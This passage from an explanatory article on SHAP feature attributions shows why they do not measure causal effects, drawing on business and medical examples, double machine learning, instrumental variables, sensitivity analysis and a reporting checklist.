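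The attributions for the regional economy are about right because the economy is independent of the other features and of product need. The shap package can draw a diagram that groups features by how much of their information about the outcome they share, and the economy appears separate from the rest. However, discounts and bug reports also look fairly independent of the other measured features. The diagram can show redundancy among measured features, but not confounding by an unmeasured variable.

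Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, which estimates an effect from the parts of the feature and the outcome that the control variables cannot predict. It correctly found no evidence that advertising has an effect (p = 0.85). The control variables included usage and the time since the last upgrade, which are the only things besides chance that influence advertising spend. Product need was not measured, but it does not bias this estimate because it affects advertising only through usage.

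The same method estimated a large negative effect for discount. Product need influences the discount directly, so controlling for the measured features leaves much of the confounding in place. A company that switched from SHAP to a causal method would still have concluded that discounts drive customers away.

Dillon and colleagues advise that, when in doubt, controlling for a feature is generally safer than leaving it out. Wrongly controlling for a feature tends to hide or split up real effects, while failing to control for one tends to produce effects that do not exist. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but it can fail badly, as when adding circulation to the model gave an effective treatment a negative coefficient.

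A finance department can still use the retention model to estimate revenue, because customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This works as long as customers and staff keep behaving as they have.

### Claims about data in business research

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or of LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around each prediction. In 42.5 per cent of the papers, the researchers treated explanations of a model as evidence about how the features relate to the actual outcome. Among the 56 papers in leading journals the rate was 16.1 per cent, which implies about 54 per cent among the others. Not all of these papers made causal claims; some claimed only associations in the data.

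Wang and colleagues mention a study that presented SHAP values as revealing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and used them to justify management decisions. Another paper promoted machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the ordinary least-squares regression that economists use.

Wang and colleagues also give typical wordings, and the formula for linear predictors shows that two of them are wrong. In the first, positive SHAP values mean that a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, and negative values a suppressive one. But any feature with a nonzero coefficient has positive attributions for people on one side of its average and negative attributions for people on the other. In the second, features with a positive mean SHAP value are recommended because they have positive effects. The mean attribution of every feature in a linear predictor is zero over the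 population, whatever the feature's effect, because deviations from the mean cancel out. A positive mean can arise only if the people in the explanation differ on average from the reference population.

Rankings by mean absolute attribution can mislead in a subtler way, because they combine the size of a coefficient with how far values typically lie from the mean. This can happen even when there is no confounding and the coefficients are true effects. Suppose that each extra point for cleanliness raises guests' satisfaction by 2, and each extra point for wifi raises it by 1. Hotels' cleanliness scores lie 0.2 points from the mean on average, and their wifi scores lie 1 point from it. The mean absolute attributions are then 0.4 for cleanliness and 1 for wifi. A manager who works on the top-ranked feature will choose wifi, although a one-point improvement in cleanliness would raise satisfaction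 twice as much.

To find out how often explanations do match the truth, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the amount of curvature and interaction in the true equation. For each data set they chose the most accurate of several types of model and compared its explanations with the equation in two ways:

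- *Direction alignment* checks whether a feature's attribution and the true outcome move in the same direction when that feature changes and the others stay fixed.
- *Strength alignment* is the rank correlation between the order of the features in the explanation and their order in an explanation of the true equation.

The explanations did well on average, but their scores varied widely. Only accurate models produced good matches, and even some of those scored very poorly. Correlation between the features was the main cause of mismatches, while curvature and interactions made little practical difference. These simulations were easier than most real applications because the features included all the causes of the outcome apart from noise.

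Both measures are also lenient. For a linear predictor, direction alignment compares only the sign of the fitted coefficient with the sign of the true one. In the running example without Z, the treatment would get a perfect score, although its coefficient of 5/3 is two-thirds too large. The tea would score zero because its attribution changes even though it has no true effect. Strength alignment takes its correct order from mean absolute Shapley values, so an explanation of the hotel model would still have to rank wifi above cleanliness to get a perfect score.

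### Examples from medicine

Medical papers from 2025 and 2026 include both misreadings of attributions and careful warnings. The examples here do not show how common either is.

*Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* (Treister-Goltzman, 2025) used 33 features to predict the percentage of babies with a low birth weight in 35 cities over 13 years. The paper acknowledges that many of the features, such as poverty and crime, could be highly correlated, but argues that the assessment of importance is "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" because SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all feature orderings.

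Averaging over orders does not correct for correlated features. It leaves the marginal values of a linear predictor unchanged, so any distortion of the coefficients by correlated features remains. Two of the four models that the paper explains are linear. One of these used only single-parent families, chlamydia infections, violent crime and air quality, and it predicted about as well as the others. It did not use poverty, racial segregation or prenatal care, which were among the most influential features in the other three models. This is what one would expect if the features can largely substitute for one another.

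Treister-Goltzman uses the rankings to propose interventions, including screening for chlamydia and cash payments to encourage prenatal visits. Although these may be good policies, and the paper cites other research that links chlamydia to low birth weight, the ranking adds little support for them. The infection rate was influential in all four models, but they all used the same data, so a confounder missing from the data would affect them all. The data also describe cities rather than individual mothers, so a city with many infections may have many babies with low birth weight even if their mothers aren't the infected women.

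Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how dangerous a causal reading could be for patients. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to detect kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that in 80 per cent of random pairs it gave the patient with kidney disease a higher risk than the patient without it. Three of its four features invited a wrong conclusion:

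- Insulin had the highest SHAP ranking, although it has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, and the model had no record of diabetes. Taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably make them sicker.
- Smoking had the lowest ranking, although it does cause kidney disease. It works by raising blood pressure, which was already in the model. A doctor who trusted the ranking might not bother to advise patients to quit.
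- Older patients had lower predicted risks, although age raises the risk in the simulation. Both age and kidney disease put people in hospital, and the data covered only people in hospital. Younger patients were therefore more likely to be there because of their kidneys.

Carriero and colleagues add that a transparent model would have the same problem, because the patterns come from the data, not the explanation method.

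Other medical papers state the limits clearly. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, used data from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment to predict live births. The woman's age and embryo quality had the highest mean absolute SHAP values, 0.494 and 0.451. In a section on interpretability and causality, they warn that these values measure associations within the model, that the data are subject to confounding, and that the two features are correlated. Younger women tend to produce better embryos, so part of the effect of age may appear in the value for embryo quality.

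Their data contain an even stronger overlap, between the quality grade and the number of embryos transferred. Some grades are used only for single transfers and the rest only for double ones, so the grade determines the number. The number is still a separate feature, with a value of 0.143. A different model could divide the credit between the two features differently and predict just as well. A patient deciding whether to have a second embryo transferred can learn nothing from the 0.143.

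*A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, a study of patients with liver abscesses, also separates statistical association from causal plausibility and names the pairs of features that are hard to tell apart, such as diabetes and age. In cancer research, where the activity of many genes rises and falls together, *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* warns against confusing SHAP's popularity with causal validity.

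### Legitimate uses

Attributions are most reliable for checking what a model depends on, because that question is about the model. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a model built to predict which patients would develop high blood pressure. Some blood-pressure drugs had high SHAP values. The patients who took them apparently had the condition already, but their records lacked the diagnosis code, and errors such as alternative spellings had kept them from being filtered out. This is a *leak*, in which a feature reveals the answer in a way that will not help with new patients. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model. Its AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.922, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

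In the same study, an assessment of the risk of falling was among the top predictors of heart attacks. It is probably a proxy, possibly for old age and frailty. Such a feature may predict well in one hospital and fail in another that assesses different patients, so the developers need to know that the model relies on it, even though the assessment does not cause heart attacks.

Attributions can also help check a model against expert knowledge. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* describes a program that searches Chinese clinical notes for reasons to give patients preventive treatment. The researchers compared the ten terms with the highest SHAP values with the medical guideline. Only two, "anticoagulation" and "trauma", matched it directly. Most of the others were indirectly connected to it, and the researchers marked "meniscus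 injury" as a possible artifact.

A surprising attribution is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is faulty. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, the negative attribution for age correctly described the hospital patients, and removing age as an apparent error could have made the predictions worse. An unsurprising attribution does not prove that the model is sound either, as advertising spend in the retention model showed.

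For images, even the claim that attributions reveal what a model relies on is in doubt. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark, which made it a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images in all three cases, even when no training image had one. Whether the watermark had been a clue explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted it. Testing the models' performance directly was much more informative, as the AUC of those trained with the clue fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats. The marginal Shapley value of a feature in a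 linear model does not have this weakness, because it is zero whenever the feature's coefficient is zero.

Attributions can also suggest hypotheses, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them this way in research. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (Komatsu, 2026) makes the same case for medicine, where researchers often have many measurements and no theory to start from. Because feature rankings can differ between models trained on the same data, Komatsu advises comparing several models, computing the uncertainty of each feature's importance and then confirming the findings in independent data. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a good sign that the explanations matched the true equation.

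These checks can expose rankings that depend on chance or on the choice of model. They are much less able to detect confounding, because independent data from the same population will contain the same confounder. In the running example without Z, every new survey of the population would confirm that tea predicts good health. The hypothesis that tea improves health would fail only if somebody assigned tea at random or found a way to adjust for health consciousness.

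## Estimating the effect when a confounder is present

Someone who wants to know whether the treatment works should specify the effect before choosing a model. In the running example, this could be the total effect, meaning how much average health would change if everybody took one more unit of the treatment. According to the causal graph, only health consciousness (Z) creates a misleading association between the treatment and health, so the analyst has to adjust for Z. The model must leave out consequences of the treatment, such as better circulation, and does not need to include the tea. Estimating the total effect of health consciousness would require a different model that leaves out the treatment.

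### Regressing residuals on residuals

One way to adjust for Z is to predict both the treatment and health from Z, subtract those predictions from the actual values, and compare the remainders, called *residuals*.

1. The best prediction of the treatment from Z is Z itself, which leaves X₁ − Z = U₁.
2. The best prediction of health from Z is 3Z, the sum of the direct effect and the effect through the treatment. This leaves Y − 3Z = U₁ + noise.
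3. Regressing the second residual on the first gives a slope of 1, the true effect.

U₁ is the part of the treatment unrelated to health consciousness, such as the part due to a doctor's advice. For the tea, the first residual is U₂, which is unrelated to U₁ + noise, so the slope is 0. These slopes are the coefficients that an ordinary regression on the feature and Z would give. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

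A developer without data on Z can remove only what the tea predicts.

| Variable adjusted for | Residual of the treatment | Residual of health | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X₁ | Y | 2 |
| The tea | X₁ − X₂/2 | Y − 3X₂/2 | 5/3 |
| Health consciousness | U₁ | U₁ + noise | 1 |

In the second row, the treatment residual has a variance of 3/2 and a covariance of 5/2 with the health residual. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the same biased estimate as before, 5/3, because both residuals still contain part of Z.

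### Double machine learning

Confounders need not act in straight lines, and there may be hundreds of them. *Double machine learning* keeps the three steps but uses flexible models for the two predictions. In its simplest form it assumes that

Y = θD + g(X) + noise

where D is the treatment, θ is its effect, X stands for the confounders and g can have any shape. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined two older ideas to make this work.

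The first idea is to take residuals of both variables, which makes the estimate less sensitive to small errors in the predictions. Flexible models usually shrink their predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise. Suppose they predict 0.9Z for the treatment and 2.7Z for health, both 10 per cent too little. The residuals then still contain 0.1Z and 0.3Z, and the slope is 1.03/1.01, or about 1.02. If the analyst instead subtracts an equally shrunken estimate of Z's direct influence, 1.8Z, from health and regresses the result on the treatment itself, the slope is 1.10. Reducing the shrinkage to 1 per cent cuts the first method's error a hundredfold, to 0.0002, but the second's only tenfold, to 0.01.

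The second idea, *cross-fitting*, deals with models that memorise their training data. The analyst divides the people into, say, five groups, trains both models on four groups and computes residuals for the fifth. The analyst repeats this until every group has residuals, then regresses all the health residuals on all the treatment residuals.

The method works only if the measured variables account for all the confounding. It also requires *overlap*: people with the same values of the confounders must differ in their treatment. The predictions must also improve quickly enough as the data grow. Ahrens and colleagues give a common benchmark, which amounts to more than halving the typical error when the sample becomes sixteen times as large. They note that no known method achieves this for an arbitrary function of many variables. In their reanalysis of an online labour market, different reasonable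 choices of machine-learning model led to qualitatively different conclusions.

A flexible model cannot correct for a missing confounder. In the running example, even a model that predicted perfectly from the tea would estimate the effect as 5/3. The estimate of the discount's effect in the customer-retention simulation failed for the same reason.

### Adjustment compared with an experiment

If a lottery decides how much treatment each person takes, health consciousness (Z) no longer influences the treatment. A regression of health on the treatment then gives a slope of 1, even without data on Z. But the experiment corrects only the treatment's coefficient. If people still choose how much tea to drink, a model trained on the experimental data with both features has a coefficient of 1 for the tea, up from 2/3, because the tea is now the only feature that carries information about Z. Our person's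 attributions would be 2 for each feature, but only the treatment's attribution is correct as an effect.

Experiments can also show how well adjustment works. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) examines a new Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random subset of devices and that other users could choose to adopt. Those who chose it used their computers more often and more intensively. Young and Dillon tried to recover the experimental result from the data on voluntary adopters.

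For a general measure of device performance, all five estimation methods gave 95 per cent confidence intervals that included the experimental estimate. This required care, including removing about a third of the devices, mostly ones that were very unlikely to adopt the feature. The prediction model also mattered. Some flexible models with default settings predicted worse than linear regression, and the worst of them gave effect estimates as biased as an unadjusted comparison.

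Every method failed for the outcome that the feature was meant to change, although the same analyst had no trouble with the other outcome using the same data. The best estimates from voluntary adopters showed a 54 per cent fall in the probability of the outcome, compared with 43 per cent in the experiment. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. One warning sign was that the measured variables explained almost none of the variation in this outcome.

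### Instrumental variables

Sometimes circumstances vary a feature in a way that resembles a lottery. An *instrumental variable* is a variable that captures such variation. Sun and colleagues list three conditions:

- *Relevance*: the instrument is correlated with the confounded feature.
- *Exogeneity*: it is uncorrelated with the hidden confounders.
- *Exclusion*: it affects the outcome only through that feature.

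Data can confirm the first condition. The other two depend mainly on knowledge of the subject, since nobody has measured the confounder.

U₁ meets all three conditions for the treatment. Its covariances with health and with the treatment are both 1, so their ratio equals the true effect of 1. When the developer instead added U₁ to the model as a feature, the treatment's coefficient rose to 3. U₁ can therefore remove the bias when used in the ratio, but increase it when used as a feature. A record of the doctor's advice alone would also work if the advice does not depend on health consciousness, though the estimate would be less precise.

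The tea would be a bad instrument because it is correlated with Z, even though it is also correlated with the treatment and has no effect on health. The ratio of covariances is 3/1 = 3, which is further from the true effect than the 5/3 from ordinary regression.

### Attributions from a model trained with an instrument

Sun and colleagues use instruments to train a model without the confounder's influence before computing attributions. A first model learns the distribution of the confounded feature given the instrument and the other features. They then train a second model on values drawn from that distribution instead of the actual ones, minimising the gap between each person's outcome and the average prediction over that person's drawn values. Ideally, the second model recovers the features' own effect plus a constant, which drops out of the attributions.

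In the running example without Z, a developer who used U₁ as an instrument for the treatment and U₂ as an instrument for the tea would obtain the predictor x₁. Our person's attributions would be 2 for the treatment and 0 for the tea. These equal the do-Shapley values, which could not be identified from a causal graph alone but can be identified with the instruments and the assumption that the equations are linear. The prediction would be 2, below the expected outcome of 4, because the model no longer uses the features as clues to health consciousness.

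With an instrument for the treatment alone, the coefficients would be 1 for both the treatment and the tea. Sun and colleagues assume that the hidden confounder does not influence the other features, but here it influences the tea. Every confounded feature needs its own source of independent variation.

Sun and colleagues generated the instrument independently of the confounder in their simulations, so the conditions held by design. With neural networks, their method had much smaller errors than ordinary attributions. With boosted trees, it usually had smaller errors too, but it did worse when the confounder was weak, because re-estimating the feature adds its own errors.

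In the wage data, the average share of pay that ordinary SHAP values attributed to education differed by 55–57 per cent from the share in a benchmark model that included ability test scores. Using the mother's years of education as the instrument reduced the error to 15–18 per cent. Sun and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 67 per cent, but the errors they list imply reductions of 67 to 74 per cent.

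### Is parental education a valid instrument?

A mother's education is relevant as an instrument because its correlation with her child's schooling is 0.34. But it also has a correlation of 0.226 with the child's IQ score, which the study uses as an indicator of the hidden confounder, ability. Sun and colleagues concede that the instrument is "not perfectly ideal" but argue that it is still usable because the second correlation is weaker than the first. Exogeneity requires zero correlation with ability, so a weaker correlation is not enough.

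Suppose the model is linear, all variables are standardized, and IQ is the only confounder. The instrument's estimate is then too high by the effect of IQ times 0.226/0.34, or 0.66. Ordinary regression is too high by the effect of IQ times the correlation between schooling and IQ, so the instrument reduces the bias only if that correlation is above 0.66. The exclusion assumption is also doubtful, because educated mothers may help their children's careers with money, advice or contacts. The instrument's closer match to the benchmark in this data set may be partly luck and does not establish that the instrument is valid.

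The quarter of birth, which Sun and colleagues used for the larger census data set, is more plausibly exogenous. American children born early in the year start school at an older age, so those who leave at 16 have had less schooling. Few parents plan a birth with this in mind. But the instrument is weak. Among people born in the 1920s, average schooling was 11.39 years for those born in the first quarter and 11.57 for those born in the fourth. An analyst estimates the return to one year of schooling by dividing the difference in wages by this difference of 0.18 years. If wages differed by 1 per cent between the two groups for any other reason, the estimated return would be off by more than 5 percentage points.

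Using many weak instruments together creates another problem. Ahrens and colleagues simulated 200 instruments, of which only six carried any information, for a treatment with no effect. Boosted trees without cross-fitting gave an average estimate of 0.37, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals never contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02 and 96 per cent of the intervals contained zero.

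### Sensitivity to a hidden confounder

An analyst with no experiment and no credible instrument can still work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. The method of Cinelli and Hazlett, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes, expresses the omitted-variable bias in terms of two proportions. R²_D is the proportion of the treatment's remaining variance that the confounder explains, after the measured features have explained what they can. R²_Y is the same for the outcome, after the measured features and the treatment. For a linear model with one hidden confounder, the size of the bias is

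√( R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) × (residual standard deviation of the outcome) / (residual standard deviation of the treatment)

In the running example without Z, and with a noise variance of 1, the ratio of standard deviations is about 1.247. Z explains 1/3 of the remaining variance in treatment and 4/7 of the remaining variance in health. The formula gives 0.535 × 1.247 = 0.67, which is the bias found earlier.

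The *robustness value* is the level that both proportions would have to reach to reduce the estimate to zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which applies the method at the travel company Booking.com, explains that a confounder below this level for both proportions cannot account for the whole estimate. In the running example, the robustness value is 71 per cent for the treatment and 41 per cent for the tea. The tea has no effect, although its robustness value may sound reassuring. Z explains only 33 per cent of the tea's remaining variance, but it can still account for the whole estimate because it explains 57 per cent of the remaining variance of health.

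Such percentages are hard for most people to interpret, so analysts often compare the hypothetical confounder with a measured variable. In an example in *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an estimate remains robust to a confounder twice as strong as a person's sex. This comparison helps only if the measured variables are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones. The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Chernozhukov and colleagues, who extended the method to machine learning, point out that the bounds assume the confounder's influences on the treatment and on the outcome align in the most harmful way. In their application, no measured variable came more than halfway to this worst case.

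Testing an estimate only against zero can miss an important error. The estimate of 54 per cent in the Windows study easily passed this test, because no plausible confounder could have reduced such a large effect to zero, but it was still 11 percentage points too high. Young and Dillon therefore recommend also testing against other values, such as the effect at which a treatment would be worth its cost. Suppose the treatment in the running example is worth its price only if it raises health by at least 1.2 per unit. A confounder that explained 31 per cent on both counts could reduce the estimate of 1.67 to that level. Z is stronger than that, and the true effect of 1 is too small to justify the price.

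### Dividing the bias among the covariates

*ConfoundingSHAP*, which divides the confounding bias instead of a prediction and gave Z 5/6 of it in the running example, defines its value function for a treatment that people either receive or do not. For a set S of covariates, let δ(S) be the average difference in outcome between treated and untreated people with the same values of the covariates in S. Let τ be the average effect after adjusting for all the measured covariates. The value function is

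v(S) = −( δ(S) − τ )

The value is zero by definition when S contains every covariate, so the shares add up to the bias of the raw comparison between treated and untreated people. A positive share means that leaving out the covariate tends to make the treatment look better than it is.

A confounder may get no credit in a Shapley explanation of a model that predicts who benefits most from a treatment, even if it contributes the most to the confounding bias. This can happen when the confounder raises the outcome equally with and without treatment, because it then cancels out of each person's treatment effect.

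The method did well in tests where the answer was known. In simulations with 17 covariates, the five true confounders ranked highest across repeated runs, ahead of variables that influenced only the treatment or only the outcome. In data from a randomised HIV trial, all shares were close to zero, as expected. When the researchers replaced the treatment and outcome with simulated ones that depended on five of the patients' characteristics, those five received the largest shares. In an observational study of 5,735 critically ill patients, a score for the severity of illness was among the variables with large shares, and the patient's identification number had almost no share.

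shapiq's *Confounding SHAP*, a worked example from a software package's documentation, shows how much depends on τ. It uses 200 simulated people and four covariates. The raw difference between treated and untreated people is 1.287 and the adjusted effect is 0.487, which leaves a bias of 0.80 to divide. The confounder receives 1.11, a variable that influences only the treatment receives 0.11, and the other two receive −0.21 each. But the data appear to follow the equations in the *ConfoundingSHAP* paper, where the true average effect is 1. If so, the actual bias is only about 0.3, and most of the 0.80 comes from a poor estimate of τ in a small sample.

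The reference is also wrong if the wrong covariates are measured. In the running example without data on Z, adjusting for the tea lowers the treatment's coefficient from 2 to 5/3. The same calculation would then attribute a total bias of 1/3 to the tea and miss the remaining 2/3. Including a consequence of the treatment overstates the bias instead. If the treatment works entirely through circulation and the developer adjusts for both circulation and Z, the coefficient falls from 2 to 0. Circulation would receive a share of 1, which is the treatment's real effect counted as bias.

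A share of zero doesn't prove that a covariate is irrelevant either, because a covariate can increase the bias in some sets and reduce it in others. The paper warns against treating the values as proof that an adjustment set is sufficient. They are most useful for deciding which known confounders to measure carefully in the next study.

### What to report with attributions

Many published attributions lack the information needed to interpret them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. It covers the model and the output, the feature definitions, the reference data, the value function, the sampling method, the mathematical properties of the attributions, the approximation error, two kinds of test, and the known ways the method can fail in the given setting.

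Sarpong and Commey write that a Shapley value reported without its value function is "an underdetermined quantity". For example, the tea's Shapley value in the model with Z could be 0 or 1.11, depending on the value function.

The background data determine what counts as average. If the developer had computed the averages from clinic patients who take an average of 2 units of the treatment, our person's attribution for the treatment would be zero under the same model. Anyone reporting attributions should therefore state who is in the reference group and how many people it contains.

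Reports should also list strongly correlated features. One of Sarpong and Commey's example reports, for a credit risk model, notes a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio and the difficulty this creates for marginal values.

The checklist includes random seeds and the variation in sampled attributions, but it does not explicitly mention results from alternative models. These are worth adding because retraining with other seeds and model types shows how much of a ranking is arbitrary. Adding or removing a suspected confounder, or a proxy for it, shows how much the attributions depend on the choice of features.

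For the model without Z, a short note could be enough: "The marginal Shapley values for a least-squares model of health, relative to the population average, are 3.33 for treatment and 1.33 for tea. The two features are correlated at 0.5. The model has no measure of health consciousness, which probably influences both features and health. Adding a questionnaire on it changed the values to 3 and 1. These values describe the model and do not estimate the effects of the treatment or the tea."
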